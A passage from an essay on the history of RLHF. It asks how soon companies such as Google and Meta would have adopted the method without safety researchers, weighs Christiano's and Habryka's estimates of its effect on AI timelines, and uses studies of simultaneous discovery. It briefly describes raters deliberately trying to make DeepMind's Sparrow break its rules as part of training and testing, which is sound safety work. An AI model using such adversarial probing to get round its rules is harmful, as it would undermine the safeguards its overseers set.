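| July 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | RLHF in several rounds | None known |
| Autumn 2023 | Hugging Face, Zephyr-Beta | DPO | None known |
| 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Mainly reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with preference training at the end | None known |

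Habryka was nearly right. Before ChatGPT, every language model in the table that a company trained with RLHF came from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, and people from the early projects worked on each one. Anthropic first described an assistant in December 2021, four months before it described the RLHF version. Amanda Askell, the first author of the December paper, is also an author of the InstructGPT paper.

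DeepMind is an exception to his claim as literally stated, because it had a working pipeline eight months before ChatGPT. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used it to train GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that supports its answers with exact quotations from web pages. They write that their training follows the 2017 paper and OpenAI's two summarisation papers. They also guarded against careless labelling much as Stiennon's team had, using only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons.

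*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a chatbot called Sparrow. Raters chose the best of several replies, and in separate conversations they tried to make Sparrow break one of 23 written rules, such as a ban on threats. One kind of reward model predicted the raters' choices and another predicted broken rules. Once Sparrow was trained, raters who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

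Both papers suggest debate, an earlier interest of Irving's, as a later step. They show how a method spreads when people change employers, but not that DeepMind would have invented it. DeepMind also didn't depend on Irving alone, because several of its own researchers had co-written the 2017 paper.

A better counterexample is eBay's 2018 translation project, which used a reward model and reinforcement learning and had no connection to safety research. But the reward model didn't improve the translations, and the team got better results with a reward based on shoppers' searches. eBay was also training a translation model rather than a general-purpose language model.

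### How close Google came

Among companies without such links, Google came closest. FLAN, from 2021, learned only by imitating answers to standard tasks, but LaMDA also learned from people's judgements of its replies. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with it, and five other workers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. In another 8,000 conversations, some deliberately meant to provoke bad behaviour, workers marked replies that violated a written list of safety objectives. The team then trained LaMDA to predict these judgements.

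To answer a user, LaMDA drafts several replies and discards any whose predicted safety is too low. It ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that raters would give the reply that label. A dull reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3.1, and a livelier one with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 3.7, so the user sees the livelier one. The team also used the predictions to pick the best 800,000 turns from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, and trained LaMDA to imitate them.

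By January 2022, Google had a learned model of human judgement and was using it to select replies and training data. Glaese and colleagues note that LaMDA's raters scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them, and that Google used no reinforcement learning. The lack of comparisons may not matter much, since Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had got slightly better translations from ratings than from comparisons. Reinforcement learning is the step that would have trained LaMDA to write high-scoring replies.

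Lambert counts rejection sampling as the most basic form of RLHF. In rejection sampling, a reward model filters candidate answers and the language model is trained to imitate the ones that pass. Google's procedure was similar, but it filtered old dialogue from the pretraining data instead of new answers from LaMDA, so it did not quite meet even this broad definition.

The company also had a business reason to move on to reinforcement learning. Drafting and scoring several replies to every message costs more than writing one, and the extra cost grows with the number of users. Reinforcement learning moves much of that expense into training, which the company pays for once.

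LaMDA also offers evidence of what companies would have rewarded. The eBay and MIT projects suggested that a company might train its chatbot on clicks or time spent talking. Thoppilan and colleagues write that they wanted interesting replies, but they treated this as a separate goal from keeping the user in conversation. They based the safety objectives on Google's published AI principles. Google, which had no apparent link to the early RLHF teams, had therefore paid for considered judgements of quality and safety, although a research team's aims might not have survived in a product that had to make money.

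### Meta's bet on its users

Meta leaned towards feedback from users. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT model on a large collection of dialogue tasks and put the result on a public website for adults in the United States. They knew about RLHF, since their review of ways to learn from conversations includes asking people to rank possible replies and cites both InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant as examples.

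But they argued that paid crowd work doesn't scale and may not reflect what real users want. They planned to publish the conversations from the website and keep improving the model using what users said and how they reacted. They recognised that users may not care enough to give useful feedback and that some will try to corrupt the system, as users had with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Glaese and colleagues confirm that BlenderBot 3 collected simple good-or-bad feedback on single replies and did not ask users to compare replies.

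### Two explanations for the gap

Perhaps Google and Meta didn't think they needed RLHF. Meta's team had read the InstructGPT paper and preferred another approach. Thoppilan and colleagues at Google mention WebGPT, but describe it only as a system that learns to imitate people, leaving out its training on human preferences. Lambert recalls that many companies still doubted they needed RLHF after ChatGPT was released. If so, the method could have gone unused for years without the people who pushed it forward for safety reasons, and they made a large difference.

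Christiano said that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have worked on it once it did. It had only just become useful, because models had only just become good enough. His language prototype had failed in 2017, and in 2019 OpenAI's summariser mostly copied text. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind got their first training examples by having a language model write tens of thousands of candidate answers and keeping those that raters approved. They say this had become practical only recently, as language models improved.

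OpenAI's products fit this explanation too. In September 2020 it published a summariser that beat human-written summaries, and it employed the people who had built it. Yet text-davinci-002, the model it was selling until November 2022, had no reinforcement learning stage. The company that knew most about the method took more than two years to put it into its main text model, so we can't infer much from the fact that other companies didn't use it over the same period.

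Habryka's test also covers very few companies. Once we exclude those with links to the early teams, Google and Meta are the main ones left that had built models of roughly GPT-3's size. Google had LaMDA by January 2022, and Meta published OPT later that year, so the two had perhaps two years of combined experience with such models before ChatGPT. If each company had a 30% chance of starting on RLHF in any given year, the chance that neither would have started is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Even with a 50% yearly chance, the chance that neither would have started is still 25%.

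Outsiders might not have seen a project that had already started, either. Irving's team and its successors took about two years to get from their first language work to good summaries. A Google team that began in 2021 and moved at the same pace would have had little to show before ChatGPT came out.

BlenderBot 3 fits the first explanation better, while LaMDA fits the second, because Google was already paying for ratings and had found that larger models alone did little for safety. The record suggests that at least one large company was moving towards something like RLHF in 2022 and another would have taken longer or ended up with a different method. It doesn't support Habryka's stronger conclusion that the absence of other pipelines shows RLHF wasn't overdetermined.

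### Copying after ChatGPT

OpenAI said in its announcement of ChatGPT that it had trained the model with RLHF, so from then on any company could read how a popular product had been trained.

Meta switched to RLHF within a year of BlenderBot 3. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of openly released models, describes RLHF with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Meta collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of training, which avoided the problem Christiano and colleagues had when they gathered all their comparisons at the start. Lambert counts five rounds of RLHF in Llama 2's training.

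Open software spread the method further. Some tools existed before ChatGPT. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Lambert built an RLHF team while working at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's Zephyr-Beta was one of the first influential models trained with DPO.

By then a newcomer could borrow almost everything it needed. The experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) started from a small version of Meta's Llama 2, which the researchers fine-tuned on 96,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. For the reward model, they used 170,000 comparisons that Anthropic had published. The Chinese recipes that Lambert describes in most detail, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, came later, when preference training was already standard.

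These companies already knew that RLHF worked and roughly how to do it, so none of this is evidence that they would have invented it. But Meta's quick change suggests that engineering wasn't the main obstacle for a large company. Without the early safety work, the delay would have depended mostly on how soon somebody tried the method seriously, and whether they kept going if the first results were poor.

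### Preference training in 2026

Preference training is now one stage of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem, so it needs no human judge or reward model. Lambert says that preference training mostly improves style and other qualities that are hard to measure, and improves capabilities less. Most of the innovation is now in RLVR and training models to reason.

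Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024 that Lambert helped write, used all three stages. The team fine-tuned on about a million examples, then trained on about a million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then ran RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts.

DeepSeek gave RLVR much more weight in training R1. It first fine-tuned the model on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until its scores stopped improving. It used the resulting model to produce material for another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them general queries. DeepSeek used reward models for general preferences only in the last stage, alongside further checkable problems. The reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

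Companies have since increased that share, and some have reorganised the whole process. Lambert describes recipes in which developers train specialist models, for instance in different skills, and then train a single model to learn from all of them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each drew on more than ten specialists. Human preferences can still guide a specialist's training, but the recipe is no longer built around them as it was for InstructGPT.

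AI systems have also taken over much of the judging. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes character training, the process Anthropic uses to give its Claude models a personality. Researchers write a trait, and the model invents questions that would bring it out, answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they express the trait. Askell, who has led work on Claude's character, said this needs no human data, although Anthropic's researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

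Companies now also publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI released its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude that explains the reasons behind its principles. Askell has said that Anthropic uses the constitution in supervised training. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intentions, but Lambert warns that they don't know how much effort each company makes to get its models to follow its document.

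He also thinks the industry now values this kind of training more for appealing to users than for safety, and notes that the same techniques can instil bad traits as easily as good ones. If he is right, companies may now be using the safety researchers' method for different reasons than the researchers had.

### What the later methods owe to RLHF

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depended on RLHF least for its basic idea. Nguyen and colleagues were training translation systems on automatic scores in 2017, and summarisation researchers had used automatic measures as rewards before they tried human ratings. Rewarding a model when its mathematical answer is correct is a more reliable version of the same approach, and anyone interested in reinforcement learning could have thought of it.

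RLHF did give companies practice with reinforcement learning on large language models. It requires software that can generate answers, score them and update billions of parameters without ruining what the model already knows. Lambert says that the newer methods build extensively on this infrastructure, and he expects people to see RLHF as what led companies to invest in reinforcement learning for language models. He has spent years building such systems, so he may give them too much credit, but the methods do overlap, and even R1's final training stage combined rewards based on human preferences with rewards for correct answers.

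Training on AI feedback draws more on learning from human preferences. It usually keeps the comparisons between responses and only replaces the human judge with an AI model, so it would have been an odd place to start for someone who had never trained a model on preferences.

Written specifications have more than one origin. Google had safety objectives for LaMDA's raters by January 2022, and Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that Sparrow's rules resemble them. Any company that pays people to judge answers has to tell them what to look for, so such documents would probably have appeared without safety research. The next step, training a model on the document itself, is easier to trace to the early safety teams, partly through Askell, who worked on InstructGPT before she worked on Claude's character.

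Without the early work on RLHF, companies might have adopted these methods in the opposite order, starting with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where scoring an answer costs almost nothing. They could have turned to human preferences later, when they already had the software and wanted their models to be pleasant to use.

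## How long the delay would have been: participants' estimates and the record of simultaneous discovery

When Christiano and Habryka argued about RLHF in early 2023, they estimated how many days or weeks sooner powerful AI would arrive because of RLHF. That is different from how long companies would otherwise have waited for the method. A three-year delay in RLHF could have delayed powerful AI by only a few days if the substitutes were nearly as good, but even a short delay could have mattered a good deal if RLHF was what made chatbots sell.

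### What Christiano and Habryka claimed

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". He thought it would become more valuable as models improved, which would make other people more certain to develop it. If companies never adopted it, he expected that would be because cruder methods worked just as well, since somebody would surely have tried it. He also thought later models might predict people's judgements well enough that a company wouldn't need to collect new ones.

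Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have done so even if RLHF had not already existed, and would then have developed it or something equally good.

Christiano also thought that any accidental contribution to AI capabilities from safety research should usually be a small part of the total, unless the details of a case showed otherwise. He reasoned that safety researchers were a small fraction of the people working on AI, that most of them weren't trying to speed it up, and that adding people to a crowded field brings diminishing returns.

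Long after publishing the essay, he added a footnote with what he called a wild guess about the effect of his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but outside the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

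Habryka thought ChatGPT's success had come mostly from RLHF. In his first reply to Christiano, he estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He later attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. When Reuters reported that ChatGPT had set a record for user growth, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

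### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable and asked how much investment there was in total. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside established ones such as Google and Microsoft. With investment defined that broadly, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%.

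Christiano guessed that if total investment rose by that much, powerful AI would arrive one or two weeks sooner. If it rose for only a single year, he expected less than a week. If progress were exactly proportional to spending, a year with 2% more money would achieve about one extra week's worth of progress, and a year with 5% more would achieve about 2.6 extra weeks' worth. His lower figure is reasonable if extra money buys less progress than the money already being spent. Taking other effects into account, he thought powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

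Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into building more general AI, so he thought each dollar would speed up progress three to five times as much as a typical dollar of AI investment. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer.

| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | Accepted $10 billion | $10 billion |
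| Increase in total AI investment | 2% to 5% | 2% to 5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar, compared with a typical one | No adjustment | 3 to 5 times |
| Time by which ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

The per-dollar multiplier explains much of the gap. Applying it to Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range. The multiplier is also one of the least certain numbers in the exchange. Habryka derived it from an earlier guess that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up powerful AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on trying to build it, and he said he was hugely uncertain about that guess.

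The total is doubtful too. Another commenter calculated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion, with an average salary of $300,000 and twice that per employee for equipment, each could employ about 55,000 people on AI. Their total staffs were only about 100,000 to 200,000, and the commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more realistic. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger percentage increase, but also make it harder to believe that one product had added so much.

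These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. By Habryka's figures, RLHF accounts for half of the eight to 16 weeks, or four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, so his share for RLHF must be small. If it was 10%, his estimate implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by one to three days through ChatGPT. The two therefore disagree much more about RLHF's effect than about ChatGPT's, mostly because they differ on how good the substitutes for RLHF were.

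Both calculations also leave out replaceability. Christiano suggested asking how much investment was moved forward and by how long. He thought people had been underestimating language models and would have realized it by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect, ChatGPT's release added only about $3 billion. This correction doesn't apply directly to RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 as well. The relevant delay for RLHF is how long OpenAI or a competitor would otherwise have taken to get it or an equally good substitute, and neither man estimated that.

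Christiano expected some of any delay to be made up later. If AI products had been worse for longer, people would have kept underestimating the technology, then increased their spending more abruptly once they realized their mistake. That would shorten both men's estimates of the delay by an unknown amount.

### Do the shares have to add up?

Christiano objected to Habryka's way of assigning credit. Investment in AI also depended on whether OpenAI existed, what Google's leaders decided, how well the transformer worked and whether Microsoft was willing to invest. Crediting each such factor with $10 billion, he thought, would soon add up to more than all the variation in AI investment.

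Habryka answered with a guess that investment could differ by about 50% from year to year, and that products accounted for half of the difference. That left between $50 billion and $125 billion for all products, so ChatGPT's $10 billion would be between 8% and 20% of that amount. He considered that share plausible for the most successful AI product of the past few years.

Christiano then pointed out a mistake, and correcting it helped Habryka's case. The variances of independent factors add, and a variance is the square of a typical deviation. Suppose that AI investment typically deviates from its expected level by $100 billion. A factor that moves it by $10 billion accounts for (10/100)², or 1%, of the variance. There could be 100 such factors, even though their effects would total $1,000 billion if they all pushed in the same direction. An effect of $10 billion is therefore much less far-fetched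 than it first sounded.

Counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to 100%. Another commenter gave the example of two people who found a company that neither would have founded alone. Each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole company, so the total is 200%. The total can also be less than 100%. If two laboratories are both about to publish the same method, removing either one changes almost nothing, even though removing both would matter.

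ChatGPT needed a capable language model, a way to train it and a decision to release it to the public, so it resembles the company with two founders. RLHF could have been essential even if the other two were as well. To find out whether it was, we need to know what OpenAI would have used instead, which we can't learn by adding up the shares.

### What the participants had at stake

TIME describes Christiano as one of RLHF's principal architects. If the method had greatly accelerated dangerous AI, he would bear some of the responsibility, so he had a reason to prefer a low estimate. He was also defending the research as valuable for safety. That claim is compatible with a low estimate, but together they give about the most favourable account possible of his work.

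Habryka also had a position to defend. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI, and ChatGPT's success seemed to prove him right. He recalled that Christiano had earlier doubted RLHF would have such a large effect, because if it were so useful, more people interested in capabilities would have been working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering the details.

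Habryka also recalled that researchers in these conversations had defended RLHF as work that probably wouldn't happen without them. That would make it awkward for the same people to say after ChatGPT that somebody else would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF wouldn't happen, and that the benefit was having it earlier. He also thought it was good to steer people towards a cleaner and more flexible method. Habryka was relying on memory, though he noted that some of his exchanges with Christiano were online, where people could look them up.

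### Would Schulman have done it?

Schulman is the only specific replacement named in the exchange, and he was clearly qualified. The host of TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, introduced him as the inventor of several of the field's standard algorithms, including the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and said he was then focused on RLHF at OpenAI. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the host said Schulman had led the creation of ChatGPT.

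Schulman's motives are harder to establish. Habryka thought that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and that he wouldn't have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. When Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he said he wanted to focus more on alignment. That shows he cared about alignment by then, but it doesn't rule out that he also wanted to build a good chatbot.

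Whether he would have done the same work also depends on how much we remove from history. If only the 2017 paper were missing, he would probably have helped its authors do the same work within a year or two. If those researchers had instead worked on mathematical theory from 2015, he would have had to choose the problem himself. He had the right skills, and after GPT-3 he would have had a suitable model. We can't infer what he would have chosen from his interest in RLHF by the time of the podcast, because his colleagues had already spent years showing that it worked.

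Schulman is also only one person at the company where the method began. If he would have taken Christiano's place, OpenAI would have lost little without Christiano, but we would still know very little about what Google or Meta would have done.

### Nielsen's view, and a world without safety-minded founders

The physicist Michael Nielsen came closer to Habryka's view. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI systems more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He compared it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random. He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Microsoft's chatbot Tay, newspapers would still have been giving AI only minor mentions. He admired Christiano's willingness to examine his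 own work, but thought Christiano was only partly facing up to how much that work would hasten dangerous systems.

The comparison with Tay makes the effect of RLHF look too large. OpenAI already had a model trained on example answers, and Google had filtered and ranked LaMDA's replies by predicted quality and safety. Neither company needed RLHF to avoid another Tay. Microsoft's Sydney supports Nielsen's argument better because it embarrassed a large company in 2023, but it too attracted enormous attention, and Microsoft kept it running. Nielsen was also writing about practical alignment work in general, including Anthropic's training on written principles. That work as a whole may well have made AI much easier to sell, even if removing RLHF alone would have changed little. Nielsen (2025) repeated the general point in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that much alignment work speeds progress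 towards catastrophic capabilities. He gave no estimate of how long others would have taken to do the same work.

Safety-minded people may have affected the timing of AI more by building language models than by training them on preferences. Christiano considered this the better argument that they had done harm. Amodei has said that his team at OpenAI scaled up its language models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another member of the team recalled that they also wanted to forecast AI's progress so that people would take safety seriously. If Amodei's account is right, the wish to learn from human preferences helped to produce GPT-3, and could have affected AI progress many times more than RLHF itself did.

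David Manheim took up this larger question in a 2025 essay that imagines AI development without safety-minded founders. In such a world, companies might have reached GPT-3's scale later, which would have delayed RLHF too, since it works poorly on weak models. But the gap between having a good language model and training it on preferences could have been short. An estimate that adds the delay in reaching GPT-3 to the delay in developing RLHF measures the influence of a whole community, including its founders and engineers, so it should be much larger than an estimate for one line of research.

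### How often do discoveries happen twice?

Christiano thought he and Habryka persistently disagreed about how technology develops. He tended to think that underlying conditions matter most, while Habryka saw more room for chance and individual decisions. The history of science offers some evidence about which view is usually right.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes hard to avoid once a culture has the necessary ingredients.

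Robert Merton, another sociologist, studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. He reported in 1961 that 179 of them had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and the other 17 had five to nine. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas and proposed that any discovery could potentially be made by more than one person independently. He argued that when only one person appears to have made a discovery, others were often working on it and stopped when they heard it had been made. Some had finished but never published, as historians found in the notebooks of Henry Cavendish and Carl Friedrich Gauss.

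We can't estimate how common multiple discoveries are from a list of them, because the list leaves out everything that only one person found. Merton partly avoided this problem by going through some 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers. In them, Kelvin acknowledged at least 32 cases in which he later learned that somebody else had independently made one of his discoveries. That is a substantial number for one scientist, but most of his work still has no known second discoverer.

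Another way to estimate the missing cases is to ask what pure chance would produce. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Each apple has one hand reaching for it on average, but the hands aren't evenly spread. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events coincide, gives the chance that exactly k hands reach for the same apple when the average is one:

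P(k) = 1 / (e × k!)

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, with 0! equal to 1. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three and 15 get four. The last three numbers are close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17.

If discovery worked like this, people would make about 632 of the 1,000 possible discoveries, and 264 of those, or 42%, would have more than one discoverer. The other 58% would have only one, even though nobody in the model is more talented than anyone else. So Merton's data fit a world in which most discoveries have a single discoverer just as well as they fit his own theory. But the model leaves out the fact that real scientists stop looking for something once they hear that it has been found. Without that news, some of the single discoveries would have become multiple ones a few years later. The 42% therefore describes how often two people succeed at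 roughly the same time, and probably underestimates how often someone else would eventually have succeeded.

### One discovery or several?

Whether RLHF counts as a simultaneous discovery depends on how narrowly we define it. If it means learning from comparisons to train an agent, it counts, because two academic groups started preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. If it means fitting a reward model to human judgements of summaries and using that model to train a summariser, OpenAI and the Darmstadt group both published it in September 2019. If it means training a large general-purpose language model on human comparisons, every company that did so before ChatGPT had staff from the early safety projects.

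The historical lists have the same difficulty, because two inventions can look identical in a one-line description and differ in the detail that made one of them useful. Someone compiling a list of multiple discoveries has an incentive to describe them broadly, and the Darmstadt summariser would probably qualify for such a list. But a company that wanted a chatbot in 2019 couldn't have used it, because its reinforcement learning only selected sentences.

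The interval between discoveries also varies widely. The two groups that started preference-based reinforcement learning presented their work at the same conference, whereas Bradley and Terry published their ranking model more than 20 years after Zermelo. Both examples support the idea that someone else would have developed RLHF for language models, but that idea alone is little help in estimating when. A delay as long as the one between Zermelo and Bradley and Terry would have left companies without RLHF until the 2040s, though that is very unlikely given how many people now work on language models.

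### Runners-up and missing leaders

If people usually abandon a project when someone else publishes first, the historical record omits many researchers who were close behind. *Scooped!*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, uses records of protein structures to study how often this happens. Scientists who work out a structure deposit it in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find pairs of teams that had independently completed the same structure before either result became public.

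The losing teams were only about 2.5% less likely to publish than the winners. Their papers were 18% less likely to appear in a leading journal and received about 20% fewer citations. Losing a race did much less harm than scientists expected, and nearly finished work rarely went unpublished.

This makes it less likely that several academic groups had almost completed a version of RLHF for general-purpose language models when OpenAI published its own, because we would probably have seen their papers. But the teams that Hill and Stein studied had already deposited their structures, so the result is weak evidence about people who were a year or two from finishing, and they matter most for a delay of a few years. It is even weaker evidence about companies, which can change direction without publishing anything.

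Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin came closer to the counterfactual by studying what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), they compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died during their active careers with similar fields whose leaders survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their new papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

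A field can therefore lose a leader and keep producing important work, some of it along new lines. For RLHF, this suggests that other researchers might have found a different way to learn from people's judgements, perhaps one closer to Google's ranking of replies or to later methods that don't use reinforcement learning. The comparison is limited because the scientists in the study had already published their main ideas, and each left behind an established field with many possible successors. In 2017 very few people were trying to train deep networks on human judgements, and Christiano wasn't a powerful figure whose presence kept others out.

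OpenAI's own project continued after Irving left, and later after Christiano did. Once a team had made the method work, no single person was essential. This can't show what would have happened if the team had never existed.

### Discoveries nobody else was near

In 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, the opposite of Merton's list. He thought researchers who wanted their own work to have a large counterfactual impact should study these cases. His tentative suggestions included Claude Shannon's information theory, because he thought nobody had come much closer to it in the 20 years after Harry Nyquist's related work. He also suggested Einstein's special relativity, because other physicists had known much of the mathematics for years without understanding what it meant.

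A list like this is biased because people remember famous discoveries and may not know about obscure rivals. Before anyone noticed Zermelo's paper on chess, Bradley and Terry might have seemed to be the first to find their model. A discovery can also look unique just because its author published early and everyone else built on it. Merton's list has the opposite bias, since historians look for second discoverers and an apparent match is enough to add a case. Neither list is a random sample of discoveries, so we can't work out the odds for RLHF by counting the entries on each.

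Gregor Mendel could appear on both lists. He published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed for more than 30 years. Someone who asked in 1890 whether another scientist would have discovered them would have found nobody close. By 1900 biologists had become interested in the right questions and knew far more about cells, and that year Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published the same laws within weeks of each other.

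Mendel's case resembles Christiano's account of RLHF, in which Christiano's team worked on the method before language models were good enough for it and had little competition because few others saw a reason to try. The number of rivals in 2019 is therefore a poor guide to how many there would have been in 2023, when large technology companies wanted chatbots.

### An estimate for RLHF

None of these studies gives a typical delay for a method like RLHF, so the best we can do is state our assumptions. Suppose that safety-motivated researchers had worked on something else, and that Google and Meta were the only other companies able to try the method from the start of 2022. If each had a 30% chance of starting a serious project in any year, the chance that at least one started within a year would be 51%. If each had only a 10% chance, the chance that at least one had started would take a little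 over three years to reach 50%.

The project itself would also have taken time. Irving's team and its successors needed about two years to get from their first language work to good summaries, but they were building their tools alongside GPT-2. A team with better models and more money might have needed one year. At the higher rate, a company would then have had the method in 2024 or 2025, two or three years after InstructGPT, and at the lower rate in 2026 or 2027.

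The lower rate is probably too low for the later years, because more companies would have been trying to improve chatbots by then. A chatbot trained only on examples could still have been popular, as Christiano expected, and its success would have given competitors a reason to look for something better. If six companies each had a 10% chance of starting on RLHF in a given year, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would start that year. A delay of two to four years therefore seems more likely than a few months or a decade.

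This estimate assumes the companies had no help from OpenAI. If Schulman had started a project there soon after GPT-3, the delay could have been less than a year. It could also have been longer if a company had tried the method, got summaries as poor as OpenAI's in 2019 and given up. For most of the delay, customers would still have had chatbots trained on examples and on the best of the models' own answers. A delay of several years in RLHF is therefore compatible with Christiano's estimate that his work brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

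## Other practices that began with safety researchers

Companies selling chatbots had an obvious use for RLHF, which may be why others would have developed it within a few years. If commercial demand leads others to develop a practice anyway, safety research should have made the most difference where customers cared least. RLHF alone can't test that idea, but safety researchers also did early work on AI feedback, rewards for each step of reasoning, tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. For each of these, as for RLHF, the questions are who did it first and why, who else was close, and whether a company needed it to sell its product.

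### Constitutional AI and AI feedback

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harm without asking people to label harmful answers (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). They wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary language and had a language model apply them.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke a bad reply. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it recommends an app. Bai and colleagues then have it criticise its answer using one of the principles and rewrite it, and the new version advises against hacking. After several rounds, they fine-tune a model on the final versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better. The researchers combine these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward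 model on both, and continue as in RLHF. Crowd workers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human labels of harm.

The team wanted to learn how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, because people may be unable to judge the work of more capable ones. It also wanted an assistant that explained its refusals and followed principles anyone could read. Finally, it wanted developers to be able to change the assistant's goals without paying for new labels, a benefit that would have appealed to any company.

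Google published its own study nine months later. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) credited Anthropic with the first attempt, but they were mainly concerned with the price of human labels and estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a separate test, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the supervised model.

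Google had trained its AI judges to follow instructions without using reinforcement learning. A company that had never used RLHF could therefore have built a competent judge by 2023, although Lee and colleagues took their comparison data from OpenAI and Anthropic. The saving was so large that another company would probably have tried AI judges within a year or two of having good enough models.

Published principles have spread less widely. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven companies in July 2025, it found detailed public descriptions of intended behaviour only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's constitution had 58 principles at the time, and a text of about 23,000 words replaced it in January 2026. OpenAI used its longer Model Spec to guide human labellers and taught its reasoning models to consult it before answering. Google DeepMind,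 Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu had published nothing comparable, though they may have had private instructions for their raters. This difference in adoption fits the idea that demand matters, since cheaper labels save every developer money, while few customers choose a chatbot for its published principles.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

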